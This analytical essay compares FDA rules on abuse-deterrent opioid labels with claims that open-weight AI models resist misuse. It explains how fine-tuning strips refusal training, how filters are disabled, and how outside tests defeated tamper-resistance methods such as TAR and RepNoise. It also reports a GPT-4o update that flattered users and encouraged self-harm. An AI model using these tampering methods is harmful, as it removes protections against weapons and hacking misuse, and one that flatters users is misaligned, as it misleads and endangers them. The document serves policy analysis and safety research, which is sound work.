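# Regulating claims that open-weight AI models resist misuse: lessons from abuse-deterrent opioids

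## Abuse-deterrent opioids, open-weight models and the claims made for them

An abuse-deterrent formulation is an opioid painkiller whose ingredients or construction make it harder, or less rewarding, to abuse. An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Although the products have little else in common, the makers of both cannot control what people do to them after release, and can only promise that they will resist misuse. Drug companies promise that a pill resists crushing, snorting or injection, and some AI developers promise that a model resists retraining for harmful uses.

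In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews drug companies' claims that their opioids deter abuse. Its non-binding guidance for manufacturers, *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015), recommends four kinds of study and explains how a company may describe the results on its label. AI developers choose their own wording when they claim in blog posts, licences and research papers that their open-weight models resist misuse.

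### How abuse-deterrent opioids work

An extended-release opioid tablet holds many hours' worth of drug and releases it slowly, so patients in constant pain can take fewer pills. The large dose also attracts people who want the euphoria that opioids produce. Crushing the tablet makes the whole dose available at once. People then swallow, snort or smoke the powder, or dissolve and inject it, and each of these methods is called a route of abuse.

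Manufacturers have tried several ways of deterring abuse. A physical barrier makes the tablet hard to crush, cut or grind, and a chemical barrier, such as a gelling agent, makes the opioid hard to extract with water or alcohol. Manufacturers can also seal an antagonist, a drug that blocks the opioid's effect, inside the tablet. The antagonist stays inactive if the patient swallows the tablet whole but takes effect if someone crushes the tablet and snorts or injects it. An aversive ingredient makes abuse unpleasant, for instance by irritating the lining of the nose. The FDA also lists implants, long-acting injections and prodrugs, which the body has to convert into the active opioid.

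Abuse-deterrent pills can still be abused. A painkiller has to deliver its opioid to the patient, so some way of getting the opioid out must remain. The FDA requires only that a property meaningfully deter abuse, not that it fully prevent it. In 2015 the agency said these technologies had not yet proved successful against the most common form of abuse, swallowing several intact pills. A claim of deterrence therefore means little unless the route of abuse, such as swallowing or snorting, is specified. People who abuse fast-acting pills that combine an opioid with acetaminophen (paracetamol) mostly take them by mouth, so an ingredient that discourages snorting may barely reduce total abuse.

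Abuse-deterrent formulations can also make opioids harder for some patients to take. Hospice patients who have difficulty swallowing may need an opioid that a nurse can crush or give as a liquid, and the FDA wants such products to stay available.

### What it means to release a model's weights

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, software has the model predict the next word in passages of text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error in its predictions. By the end, the weights hold what the model has learned, including grammar, programming, chemistry and a tendency to refuse certain requests, which developers usually train in at a late stage. Developers release the weights by publishing them as a file. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can then run the model without asking the developer.

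Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. Companies use it to adapt a model to their own code or documents, but it can also remove a model's refusals. If the examples pair dangerous requests with helpful answers, each training step makes the model a little less likely to refuse such requests, and after enough steps it stops refusing them. This is called harmful fine-tuning, and it is the best-known kind of tampering. Other kinds edit the weights directly or interfere with the model's internal activity while it runs. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Fine-tuning can also bring out harmful behaviour when no one intends it to.

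Much of the protection around a commercial chatbot sits outside the weights. On the company's servers, one program checks each request for signs of misuse, and another checks the model's answer before the user sees it. The company can also ask customers who they are, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. These protections depend on the model running on the company's computers. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own machine without installing the checking programs. Developers can publish filters alongside the weights, and honest businesses may well want them, but Casper and colleagues call such filters trivial for anyone with access to the model to disable. In *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about a study of the same name, the research group EleutherAI extends the point to trained refusals, which it thinks could plausibly work only where the developer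 monitors the interface.

The developer of an open-weight model also cannot undo a faulty release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its chatbot models. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

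A filter that runs outside an AI model is comparable to a drug's packaging. The FDA avoids calling pills "tamper-resistant" because US rules already use that term for packaging. AI researchers use "tamper resistance" to mean how much effort an attacker who has the weights needs to undo a safeguard built into the model.

### Two releases from late 2026

Amazon (2026) published the weights of Ergo, a model for software engineering and office work, on 1 December, and advertised the freedom to customise it with one's own data. A day later, Cornelißen (2026) reported in *Amazon Ergo* that the licence allows users to fine-tune, modify, pass on and sell the model, but forbids them to circumvent its safeguards deliberately. Versions with the safeguards circumvented were already circulating on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and anyone who uses one breaks the licence. The licence governs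 users' conduct and does not show how hard the safeguards are to remove, but how quickly the altered versions appeared suggests that it was not very hard.

The model's size also offers little protection against tampering. The smallest official version of Ergo takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight data-centre processors, depending on the type, so hardly anyone will tamper with it at home. But only one capable person has to do the work, because others can copy the result, whereas crushing a pill defeats the protection in that pill alone.

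The French company Mistral released Mistral Large 4 more slowly. It opened the model to the public through its own servers on 6 October 2026, but held back the weights while security specialists, vetted partners and state authorities tested a version with less moderation and expanded hacking abilities. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) says this period was planned to last roughly three weeks. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the release of the weights on 29 October.

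When Mistral released the weights, it reported that the model refuses an average of 96.6% of malicious requests about hacking, across prompts from three test sets. That was the highest rate the company measured among open models; Kimi K3 reached 94% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 51%. Testers calculate such a rate by sending requests to the model and counting refusals. It doesn't show how the model behaves after somebody has fine-tuned it.

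Three weeks earlier, Mistral had argued that customers should want the weights because a provider's refusals can block legitimate security research, while organisations that run the model themselves can work "under their own policies". The argument for crushable opioids in hospices is much the same, and it has some merit. But it fits poorly with offering a refusal rate as a safety feature.

### Five claims a developer can make

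Developers can make at least five different claims about misuse, and evidence for one may be worthless for another:

1. The model refuses harmful requests as shipped.
2. Its safeguards survive a stated amount of tampering.
3. It lacks the dangerous knowledge.
4. It is not dangerous even after tampering.
5. It adds little to what is already available.

Mistral's 96.6% is the refusal rate of the model as shipped. The figure is useful to a business that wants to offer the model to customers, and it is relevant to casual misuse by people who don't alter it. Even without alteration, about three requests in a hundred got through, and jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a refusal, can work on both open and closed models. Jailbreaking an unaltered model is roughly like swallowing a handful of intact pills, which a barrier against crushing does not prevent.

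A claim that a model's safeguards survive tampering needs to state how much tampering they survive. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most hope to make the work onerous. This is close to the FDA's position on pills, and it means that calling a model "tamper-resistant" without giving a figure is either false or empty. For the study *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text on dual-use biology (biology that can serve both peaceful and hostile ends) from their models' training data. The study reports that the models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Given these figures, a reader can ask what that much training would cost an attacker, or whether another method would defeat the safeguard.

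The technique in that study, pretraining data filtering, also supports the claim that a model lacks the knowledge. O'Brien, who took part in the study, explains that refusal training suppresses unsafe knowledge but leaves it in the weights, and attackers can easily remove the suppression by fine-tuning. A model that never learned the material has no such knowledge to uncover. In a press release from the University of Oxford (2025), Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute, another member of the team, said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". His statement omits that the experiments concerned one field, used stand-ins for real knowledge of biological threats, and stopped at a certain amount of training.

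Claims that a model lacks harmful knowledge need testing. Wei, Siegel and Henderson write in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that developers rely on filtering to prevent misuse of open biological models such as Evo 2, which learn from biological sequences such as DNA instead of ordinary text. Scale AI, a company that took part in the research they describe, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in such a model's hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it. For language models, Casper and colleagues find mixed results. Filtering out a whole scientific domain seems more durable than filtering out toxic language or a niche topic, and one attempt at filtering with gpt-oss was ineffective. An attacker can also supply the missing knowledge by training the model on it or pasting a document into the prompt. The value of a claim that knowledge is missing is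 roughly proportional to the recovery cost, which is the expense of restoring the capability.

A claim that a model is not dangerous even after tampering depends on the most the model can do for an attacker, rather than on its safeguards. To support the claim, the developer has to remove the model's refusals and train it on dangerous material, as an attacker would, and then measure what it can do. Amazon's safety framework requires the company to assess every release for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with offensive hacking and with automated AI research. For an open-weight model, such an assessment supports the claim only if the assessors also tested a tampered copy.

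Opioids offer no good counterpart to this claim, because a crushed pill still contains its dose. The closest is a new molecule that enters the brain slowly however it is taken. For AI, the claim was easier to make when open models were weak. On private software tasks, Amazon scored the open-weight model Ergo at 65.4, against 55.3 for GPT-5.5 and 40.8 for Opus 4.8, both closed models of the previous generation. Coding scores don't measure a model's ability to help with weapons, but it is no longer safe to assume that an open-weight model is weak in general.

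Whether a model adds much to what is already available depends on which models it is compared with. On an independent index of skill at finding and fixing security flaws, Mistral gives its released model 51% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, 57%, so by that comparison the release added little. Mistral Large 4 added a great deal compared with the closed models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on one test within the index, which requires a model to reproduce a real vulnerability and then patch it. Mistral reported 82% for the preview version on that test, while the two closed models scored near zero because they refused the task.

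The FDA holds that a company can generally show that a drug deters abuse only by comparing it with another product. This comparison gets stricter as the market improves, because if a similar pill already has deterrent properties on its label, the company should test its new pill against that one. When a developer claims that an open-weight model adds little risk beyond that of existing models, the comparison instead gets more lenient as capable models are released, since each one makes the next look more harmless.

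People act on such claims. Doctors cannot test a tablet themselves, so they choose between painkillers partly by what the label says. The FDA uses "abuse-deterrent" to mean only that the risk of abuse is lower than it would be without the deterrent property, so a doctor who reads it as "safe" has misread it. With AI, the claims also affect whether a model is released. Mistral put its refusal rate in the announcement that released the weights, and Casper recommended data filtering in the Oxford press release as a way for developers to balance safety with innovation in open AI. If a claim proves wrong, a drug company can still change the pills it has yet to sell, but an AI developer can improve only its next model, because copies of the last one stay in circulation.

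Drug companies run their own studies, just as Mistral ran its own refusal test, but the FDA reviews the drug studies and decides what the label may say. For open-weight models, the question is what evidence each of the five claims should require and who should check it.

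## How the FDA matches label wording to four kinds of evidence

OxyContin, an extended-release tablet of the opioid oxycodone, went on sale in the United States in 1996. Its label included the statement that delayed absorption, which the tablets provide, "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". Abuse liability is how likely a drug is to attract abuse. The same paragraph describes OxyContin's abuse liability as similar to morphine's. *Declaration of Christopher J. Stanley* (Stanley, 2019) reproduced the label for a Utah case against the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma.

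Purdue admitted in an *Agreed Statement of Facts* (2007), filed with the US District Court for the Western District of Virginia, that it had no clinical study showing OxyContin was less addictive or less open to abuse than other painkillers. Its trials had shown only that OxyContin taken every twelve hours was as safe and effective as ordinary oxycodone taken every six. An FDA medical officer who reviewed the safety data in October 1995 wrote, "I would not allow a 'better' claim."

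The FDA approved the label two months later with the sentence in it. Purdue Pharma (2017) told the radio programme Marketplace that the FDA had suggested the wording and required no studies to support it. Robert Reder, the Purdue employee who discussed the label with the agency, testified that he had not asked for the sentence and that it rested on the "rate hypothesis", the idea that people find a drug more rewarding the faster it takes effect. The FDA also relied on the record of MS Contin, Purdue's controlled-release morphine, which had been on the market for years without significant reports of abuse. Marketplace pointed out that the sentence was added between a draft label of December 1994 and one of August 1995. Purdue held focus groups between those dates in which some doctors objected to OxyContin's abuse potential, but it denied any connection between the focus groups and the sentence.

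The rate hypothesis has held up well enough that the FDA still asks companies to measure how fast a drug's level in the blood rises. But it supports the sentence only for tablets that people swallow whole. At least three of the six papers Purdue cited in its defence concerned sedatives, and none of the passages it quoted dealt with a crushed tablet. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, reported in *Prescription Drugs* (2003) that the FDA had not recognised that dissolving and injecting the drug could disrupt its slow release. Yet the label warned patients that crushing a tablet could release a toxic dose at once. FDA officials later called the original wording "unfortunate". Mistral's refusal rate has much the same limitation, because it was measured on the unaltered model.

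### What Purdue made of the sentence

Purdue instructed its sales representatives to use the sentence in promotion. Some of them told doctors it meant that OxyContin caused no "buzz", was less addictive and would help to "weed out" addicts. In January 1996 the company had dropped a line about "fewer peaks and valleys" in blood levels from its launch material, after the FDA asked it to show the levels for both drugs so that readers could judge the claim. In December 1998 a pharmacist working for Purdue used an inaccurate graph to teach its district sales managers much the same claim, and added that the smoother levels meant less euphoria and less potential for abuse.

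By March 2000 Purdue supervisors had received reports of abuse from several communities. In November the company added the missing condition, "when used properly for the management of pain", to the sentence, but some representatives kept making the same false claims until mid-2001. By then annual sales had grown from about $45 million in 1996 to more than $1 billion. GAO listed the original label, the tablet's strength and its wide availability among the factors that may have contributed to abuse, but found the data on abuse too unreliable to test the link with availability.

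In July 2001 the FDA approved a new label without the sentence. The revised *OxyContin CII (Oxycodone HCl Controlled-Release) Tablets Package Insert* opens with a boxed warning, the strongest the agency can place on an approved drug, that OxyContin has "an abuse liability similar to morphine". The 1995 label had included the same words further down.

The Purdue Frederick Company, the Purdue business that was prosecuted, pleaded guilty in May 2007 to misbranding OxyContin with intent to defraud or mislead, a felony. Three executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanours that required no proof that they knew of the conduct. The total payment was $634,515,475, according to *The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc. and Top Executives Plead Guilty* (2007), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Virginia. In *Opinion and Order*, Judge Jones accepted the pleas that July and set out the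 company's $600 million share. Of that share, $500,000 was a fine, the statutory maximum, $276.1 million was forfeiture, and most of the rest settled government and private claims.

The case depended on what Purdue's staff told doctors. The staff could interpret the approved sentence broadly because it didn't specify a route of abuse, a study, or the drug OxyContin was supposed to improve on.

### From tiers of claims to categories of evidence

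Purdue replaced the original tablet in 2010 with one that is harder to crush and to prepare for injection, and the FDA then had to decide what a label could say about such products. Its first general answer was a draft guidance in January 2013. As Gaffney (2013), in *FDA Guidance 'Incentivizes' Abuse-Deterrence Studies for Opioids*, reported, the draft offered companies four tiers of claims:

- Tier 1: the product has a physical or chemical barrier to abuse.
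- Tier 2: it blocks or reduces the drug's effects when someone manipulates it.
- Tier 3: it results in a meaningful reduction in abuse.
- Tier 4: it has reduced abuse in the community.

The FDA's final guidance of April 2015 sets out four categories of evidence and gives sample label texts for different combinations of them. The agency still listed it as final in March 2026. For most products, the FDA wants all three kinds of study that are possible before launch, and it expects most label statements to draw on more than one kind.

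### Category 1: the laboratory

In Category 1 studies, laboratory staff try to defeat the product. They test the exact formulation the company intends to sell, starting with simple household methods and moving on to more sophisticated ones, and record how much effort each takes. They do the same to a comparison product. The FDA suggests that companies consider asking people who abuse prescription opioids how they would try to defeat the product. Once a method has worked, staff don't need to try harder versions of it.

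The laboratory's measurements depend on how the drug is abused. For snorting, it measures how fine the resulting powder is; for smoking, how much drug vaporises; and for injection, how much opioid ends up in a syringe. The tests matter for patients as well as abusers, because a patient may cut a tablet to make it easier to swallow or take it with alcohol, and either can release the dose too quickly.

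The FDA sets no general pass mark. The laboratory has to describe how the product fails as well as how it resists manipulation. Researchers then use the most effective manipulation from the laboratory in studies on people, so a company that tested only clumsy methods in the laboratory would weaken all its later evidence.

### Category 2: levels in the blood

Category 2 studies measure how manipulating a product changes opioid levels in the blood. Volunteers take the new product and the comparison product, each in intact and manipulated form, and researchers test their blood over several hours. Each volunteer usually takes every version, on separate occasions, so that researchers can compare the versions within the same person. The volunteers can be healthy people with no history of drug use, provided they also take naltrexone, which blocks opioids' effects. For studies of snorting, the FDA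 wants only people who have snorted opioids before.

The main results are the highest opioid concentration in the blood, the time taken to reach it, and the total exposure, including exposure in the first half hour or two hours. A deterrent extended-release tablet does well if it still releases its opioid slowly after being crushed. If manipulating a product doesn't change the opioid concentration over time when people swallow or snort it, the FDA may not require Category 3 studies of those routes. Crushing a product that relies on a sealed-in antagonist should instead release the antagonist along with the opioid.

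### Category 3: whether experienced users like it

A slower rise in a drug's blood level suggests that the drug will be less rewarding, but doesn't show that it is. For Category 3 studies, companies recruit recreational opioid users who have experience with the route being tested. These volunteers should generally not be physically dependent on opioids. They also should not be in treatment or seeking it, because taking part could cause a relapse. Before the main study, each volunteer has to show that they can tell the ordinary opioid from a placebo and can tolerate the dose.

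The study is randomised and double-blind, so neither the volunteers nor the staff who deal with them know which product each volunteer gets. Blinding is hard to maintain when the products look different. Crushed deterrent tablets may make a bulkier or coarser powder, which people who snort drugs will notice and which may be part of what puts them off. To test injection, researchers prepare a sterile solution with the amounts of opioid and antagonist that the laboratory found could be extracted, because the other ingredients in crushed tablets may be unsafe in a vein.

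The volunteers rate how much they like the drug at that moment on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. The main result is each person's highest score, usually within eight hours. Researchers first check that the ordinary opioid scores at least 15 points higher than the placebo, because if people don't like the ordinary opioid, the study can't show that they like the new one less.

They then compare the two opioids. If C is the mean peak score for the manipulated ordinary product and T the mean peak score for the manipulated deterrent one, the company has to show that

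C − T > f × (C − 50)

where f is a fraction between 0 and 1 that the company writes into the study plan in advance. The right-hand side is the margin. It depends on how far above neutral people rated the ordinary product, so a drug that people like very much needs a larger drop.

Suppose the ordinary product scores 85, the deterrent one scores 60, and the company has set f at 0.3. The ordinary product scores 35 points above neutral, so the margin is 0.3 × 35, or 10.5 points. The products differ by 25 points, which exceeds the margin by 14.5.

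The 14.5-point surplus could still fail the test, because the means come from a limited number of volunteers and another group might have scored differently. To pass at the FDA's 2.5% significance level, a result this favourable must have at most a 2.5% chance of occurring if the true difference is no bigger than the margin. In practice, the 95% confidence interval around the surplus must lie entirely above zero. An interval from 6 to 23 would pass and one from −2 to 31 would fail, although both are centred on 14.5.

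A mean can also hide a divided group. If half the volunteers rated the deterrent product 35 and half rated it 85, the mean would still be 60, but half of them would like it as much as the ordinary one. The FDA therefore asks for a second analysis based on each person's percentage reduction:

reduction = (c − t) / (c − 50) × 100%

Here c and t are one volunteer's peak scores for the ordinary and the deterrent product. A volunteer who scored them 85 and 60 has a reduction of 25/35, or 71%. The company can show either that more than half of the volunteers had a reduction of at least f (30% in this example) or that the median reduction was larger than f. The divided group would fail the first test because exactly half is not a majority.

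The FDA considered measuring each reduction from the volunteer's placebo score instead of from 50, and explains the problem with this. A volunteer who gave the placebo 65 would have a reduction of 25/20, or 125%, only because they liked the placebo. Even after the screening, about one volunteer in ten scores a placebo above 65 in the main study, and the agency suggests that companies may need to give their results less weight.

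The test's weak point is the fraction f, which the FDA does not set. A company that chose 0.1 would face a margin of only 3.5 points in the example above. The agency discusses the plan with the company beforehand, but it concedes that nobody has settled what difference in liking matters clinically. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that a product "passed" a Category 3 study unless they know f.

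The FDA also considers measures other than the main score. In a briefing document for its outside advisers, the FDA (2018) described a study in which people took Arymo ER, a morphine tablet, by mouth. They liked it less than the comparison drug but showed no statistically significant drop in willingness to take it again. The agency concluded that it could not expect the tablet to reduce oral abuse.

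### Category 4: abuse after launch

Category 4 studies track what happens after a product goes on sale, whereas the first three categories concern what it might do. The FDA requires these studies of every company whose opioid carries a deterrence claim, including Purdue for its reformulated OxyContin. They measure misuse, abuse, addiction, overdose and death. Researchers have to count abuse both overall and by route of administration, using data that represent the whole country or several large regions. At least one study should cover a high-risk group, such as people already known to abuse drugs, but the company cannot rely on such groups alone.

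Suppose abuse of a product falls by a third after a company reformulates it. The new tablet may be responsible, but so may a police campaign, a state database that catches patients who collect prescriptions from several doctors, or a change in the supply of other drugs. The FDA therefore asks researchers to measure abuse from before the change and to compare the product with several other opioids, choosing the main ones before anyone collects data. If abuse of those opioids also fell by a third, the new tablet probably had little effect. Researchers also have to calculate abuse both per person and per prescription or tablet sold, because people will abuse a drug less if doctors stop prescribing it, whatever its design.

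Other information, such as street prices or discussions on social media, can support the formal studies but cannot replace them. In 2015 the FDA wrote that best practices for these studies did not yet exist. It asked researchers to find out, among other things, how a difference in Category 3 scores translates into a difference in abuse in the community. Until that is known, the results of a drug-liking study are only a prediction about abuse in the community.

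### What the label may then say

The guidance includes sample label texts, with "Tradename" in place of the product's name. The table lists the central claim in each text and the abuse described there as still possible.

| Evidence | Claim in the sample label | Abuse still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | "expected to deter intravenous abuse" | By the oral and nasal routes |
| Categories 1 and 2 | "expected to deter oral, nasal and intravenous abuse" | Swallowing the intact product |
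| Categories 2 and 3 | "expected to deter abuse via the oral, intranasal, and intravenous routes" | By all three of these routes |
| Category 4 together with earlier studies | "demonstrated a reduction in the abuse of Tradename in the community setting" | Injecting, snorting, and swallowing the intact product |

Every text lists the routes of abuse it covers, which the 1996 sentence did not. The verb also depends on the evidence. A company with only laboratory and clinical results, however good, can say only that it *expects* its product to deter abuse, and it must add on the label that such studies may not fully predict what happens after approval. The company needs Category 4 data to say that the product *has reduced* abuse.

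The caveats are less consistent. The warning in the sample text for Category 1 covers swallowing and snorting but omits injection, the route the product is supposed to deter. A hurried reader could take this to mean that injection is impossible. Elsewhere in the guidance, the FDA insists that labels should describe abuse as more difficult, "not impossible", so the omission looks like careless drafting.

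Real labels follow the same pattern. In April 2013, the FDA approved label text for reformulated OxyContin that describes the tablet's properties as "expected to make abuse via injection difficult" (quoted in Citeline's *OxyContin Revised Labeling Expects Less Abuse Via Injection, Snorting*). The agency also asks its advisers about each route of abuse separately. In November 2018, it asked them whether a new oxycodone tablet, MNK-812, could be expected to deter snorting, and then asked the same about injection.

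Failed studies can appear on a label too. Apadaz, a fast-acting painkiller that the FDA approved in February 2018, contains a prodrug that the manufacturer hoped would deter abuse. Studies did not show that it did so for any route, and the label reports the negative results. The FDA reasoned that doctors need to know when studies have failed to show that a product designed to deter abuse does so. Otherwise, a company could advertise the design without disclosing the results.

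### Rules on comparison, effect size, secrecy and revision

The FDA applies four further rules to these claims. The first is that a new product must be compared with an approved deterrent version of the same opioid, if one exists. If the new product is easier to manipulate than the approved one, it may not qualify for any deterrence wording, even if it is much harder to crush than an ordinary tablet. The FDA could therefore refuse a claim for a tablet that would have earned one on the same data a few years earlier, before any deterrent version was approved.

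The agency also sets no minimum effect. It writes that "no absolute magnitude of effect can be set" because it expects products to improve, and it judges all the evidence together. In Category 4 too, a reduction that counts as meaningful today may not count later. The standard can therefore rise above the level of the first mediocre product, but a company cannot know in advance what result will be enough, and outsiders cannot easily check whether the FDA has treated two companies alike.

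Labels describe Category 1 work only in general terms, to avoid giving abusers a "road map" for defeating the product. The FDA has reason to be careful, since GAO thought OxyContin's original warning against crushing might have shown some people how to abuse it. But a doctor who reads that a tablet resists "a variety of tools and solvents" cannot judge how thorough the testing was, and has to trust the FDA, which sees the full data. For Categories 2 and 3, the FDA wants the label to describe the studies' design and results in enough detail to support the claim.

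Finally, a product can lose its abuse-deterrence claim. The FDA expects that people may learn to overcome a deterrent over time, and may require a new label if the product no longer meaningfully deters abuse. It may do the same if studies after launch don't confirm the expected reduction in abuse, or if they show people switching to a more dangerous way of taking the drug. For example, a tablet that deters snorting but not injection could push people towards needles, which can spread infectious diseases. The agency therefore wants companies to consider such shifts when they design the product.

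### Generic copies and the list of labelled products

A generic drug is a cheaper copy of a brand-name one, and pharmacies can often substitute it for the original. If the copy were easier to crush, people looking for a drug to abuse could seek it out. FDA's *General Principles for Evaluating the Abuse Deterrence* (2017) asks the maker of a generic to show that it is "no less abuse deterrent" than the original by all potential routes of abuse. This includes routes for which the original has no abuse-deterrence claim, because a generic that was easier to abuse by one of those routes could shift abuse towards that route.

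The copy must match the original's deterrent performance but can use different technology. The generic's maker tests both products in steps of increasing difficulty, using the most effective manipulation it can find for each. If the original releases at least half its opioid within 30 minutes at some step, the FDA considers it to have no deterrence at that level of effort, so the copy doesn't have to show any there. The 2015 guidance has no comparable threshold. The problem is also easier for generics, because their makers have a fixed target, which makers of new products lack.

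The FDA's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioid Analgesics* lists opioids whose labels describe abuse-deterrent properties in line with the agency's guidance. In November 2018 there were ten such products, none of them generic. The FDA's details for each are below, where "oral" means taking the product crushed or chewed, not swallowing it whole.

| Product | Opioid | Approved | Routes it is expected to deter | Discontinued or withdrawn by November 2018 |
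|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeda | Morphine | 2009 | Oral, nasal | No |
| OxyContin (reformulated) | Oxycodone | 2010 | Nasal, injection | No |
| Targiniq | Oxycodone | 2014 | Nasal, injection | Yes |
| Hysingla ER | Hydrocodone | 2014 | Oral, nasal, injection | No |
| Morphabond ER | Morphine | 2015 | Nasal, injection | No |
| Xtampza ER | Oxycodone | 2016 | Nasal, injection | No |
| Troxyca ER | Oxycodone | 2016 | Oral, nasal | Yes |
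| Arymo ER | Morphine | 2017 | Nasal, injection | Yes |
| Vantrela ER | Hydrocodone | 2017 | Oral, nasal, injection | Yes |
| Roxybond | Oxycodone | 2017 | Nasal, injection | No |

Embeda and Troxyca ER contain a sealed-in opioid antagonist. The antagonist reduced drug liking in studies that simulated injection, but the FDA held that only data collected after launch could show whether this would reduce real injection. Embeda's manufacturer discontinued it in 2019.

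Four of the ten had left the market within about four years of approval, so a deterrence claim evidently does not guarantee sales. Mezher (2017), in *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids: FDA Finalizes Guidance for Generics*, reported that most opioids dispensed in the United States were fast-acting generics with no deterrent. Scott Gottlieb, then head of the FDA, blamed the higher price of the deterrent products and doctors' unfamiliarity with them. Careful label wording has a limited effect if most prescriptions are for other products.

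### How doctors read the term

Many doctors have also misunderstood the claim. In 2014 researchers mailed a survey to a nationally representative sample of 1,000 internists, family physicians and general practitioners. The adjusted response rate was 58%. Of those who responded, 46% wrongly said that abuse-deterrent opioids were less addictive than ordinary versions. Only two-thirds knew that the most common way to abuse opioids was to swallow the pills whole, which the deterrents do little to prevent.

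Even if a deterrent works perfectly against crushing, a patient who swallows the tablets as prescribed still gets the same opioid at the same dose and can become addicted. The doctors assumed that less abuse meant less addiction, an inference Purdue's representatives had encouraged in the 1990s. The survey came before the final guidance, so it cannot show whether the more specific labels helped, but it suggests that the term "abuse-deterrent" reaches more people than the sentences that qualify it.

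A later survey raises a different doubt, about whether doctors use the information. *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids: A Survey of Physician Beliefs, Behaviors, and Psychology* covers 374 Kentucky physicians in 2019. Only a third considered abuse deterrence when prescribing opioids, although 55% thought all opioid painkillers should be required to be abuse-deterrent, and 74% wanted insurers to be required to cover those that are. The researchers invited every licensed physician in the state, so those who answered were probably more interested in the subject than most.

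The FDA has responded mainly by repeating the correction. In its guidance on generics it added that abuse-deterrent products "do not prevent addiction", and in its 2018 briefing it put in bold type that they are not abuse-proof, "nor are they less addictive". Pink Sheet's *When Is An Abuse-Deterrent Claim FDA Approved?* reported that the agency also saw people in the market confusing the claims it had approved with those that companies make for themselves. To correct this, the FDA explained in a statement carried by Healthcare Packaging that some manufacturers had added features meant to deter abuse without sufficient evidence that they worked, and it referred doctors and patients to its list. In the research needs at the end of its 2015 guidance, the FDA asks for a more practical remedy, a simple graph or chart to show prescribers how much a product affects each route of abuse.

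## Measuring the effort needed to undo a model's safeguards

Laboratory staff testing a pill for the FDA's Category 1 try to defeat its abuse deterrents and record how much effort each method takes. Testers of an open-weight model can similarly tamper with a copy and record what it took to weaken the safeguards. AI researchers have no agreed measure of that effort. They count training steps, examples, tokens, processor hours or dollars, and a safeguard that looks strong by one measure can look weak by another.

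### How the safeguards work

Refusal training is the most common safeguard. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it when it refuses. The knowledge needed to answer those requests stays in the weights. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) lists several studies in which a few steps of further training removed the refusals.

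Circuit breaking changes a model's internal activity. Each layer of the model turns the text being processed into a long list of numbers, which later layers use to produce an answer. Developers train small additions to several layers, aiming to keep these numbers the same for harmless text but make them unrelated to the original ones for dangerous text, so that later layers can't use them to produce an answer. The dangerous knowledge may still be in the weights, though. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, further training quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, even when the training text was harmless.

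Developers can also rehearse the attack. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They start with a model whose internal response to dangerous text they have already scrambled. Their software fine-tunes a copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and checks what the copy has relearned. It then adjusts the original so that the next attacked copy will relearn less, and repeats the cycle 750 times. In simplified form, the training looks for weights θ that minimise

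a × D(θ after attack) + b × H(θ)

Here D measures how confidently the attacked copy predicts dangerous text, and H measures the damage to the original model's harmless abilities. The developer sets a and b. Increasing a puts more emphasis on resistance and less on keeping the model useful.

The choice of D mattered a great deal. When the researchers instead tried to maximize the attacker's training errors, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker quickly recovered.

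Filtering a subject out of the pretraining data leaves no suppressed knowledge of it for an attacker to release. The attacker has to teach the model the subject, which requires more training and suitable text.

### When outsiders repeat a developer's test

TAR looked like a breakthrough when its developers, Tamirisa and colleagues, tested it on an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. They measured dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. Its questions cover expert knowledge that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself. Without a defence, the model scored 70.5% on biology. The TAR model averaged 35.2% across 26 fine-tuning attacks, which typically lasted 500 steps, while models with four other safeguards averaged between 61% and 66%. TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated questions by 10.6 percentage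 points on average, and its developers reported that it held up less well against some kinds of fine-tuning that they had not rehearsed.

An earlier version of the TAR paper had claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues tested the published TAR model and another method, Representation Noising (RepNoise). RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues repeated that test with the developers' own model, code, data and settings, changing only the order of the training examples, which they randomized. The original code had fixed the order, so every run of the attack was identical. Once the order varied, some attacks on both RepNoise and TAR succeeded by chance alone.

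Other small changes also had large effects, such as a different implementation of the same training or a slightly different format for the test questions. An attacker could have stumbled on any of these simply by trying again. The revised paper on TAR claims resistance to "hundreds of steps" and thanks Qi and four of his colleagues for useful discussions.

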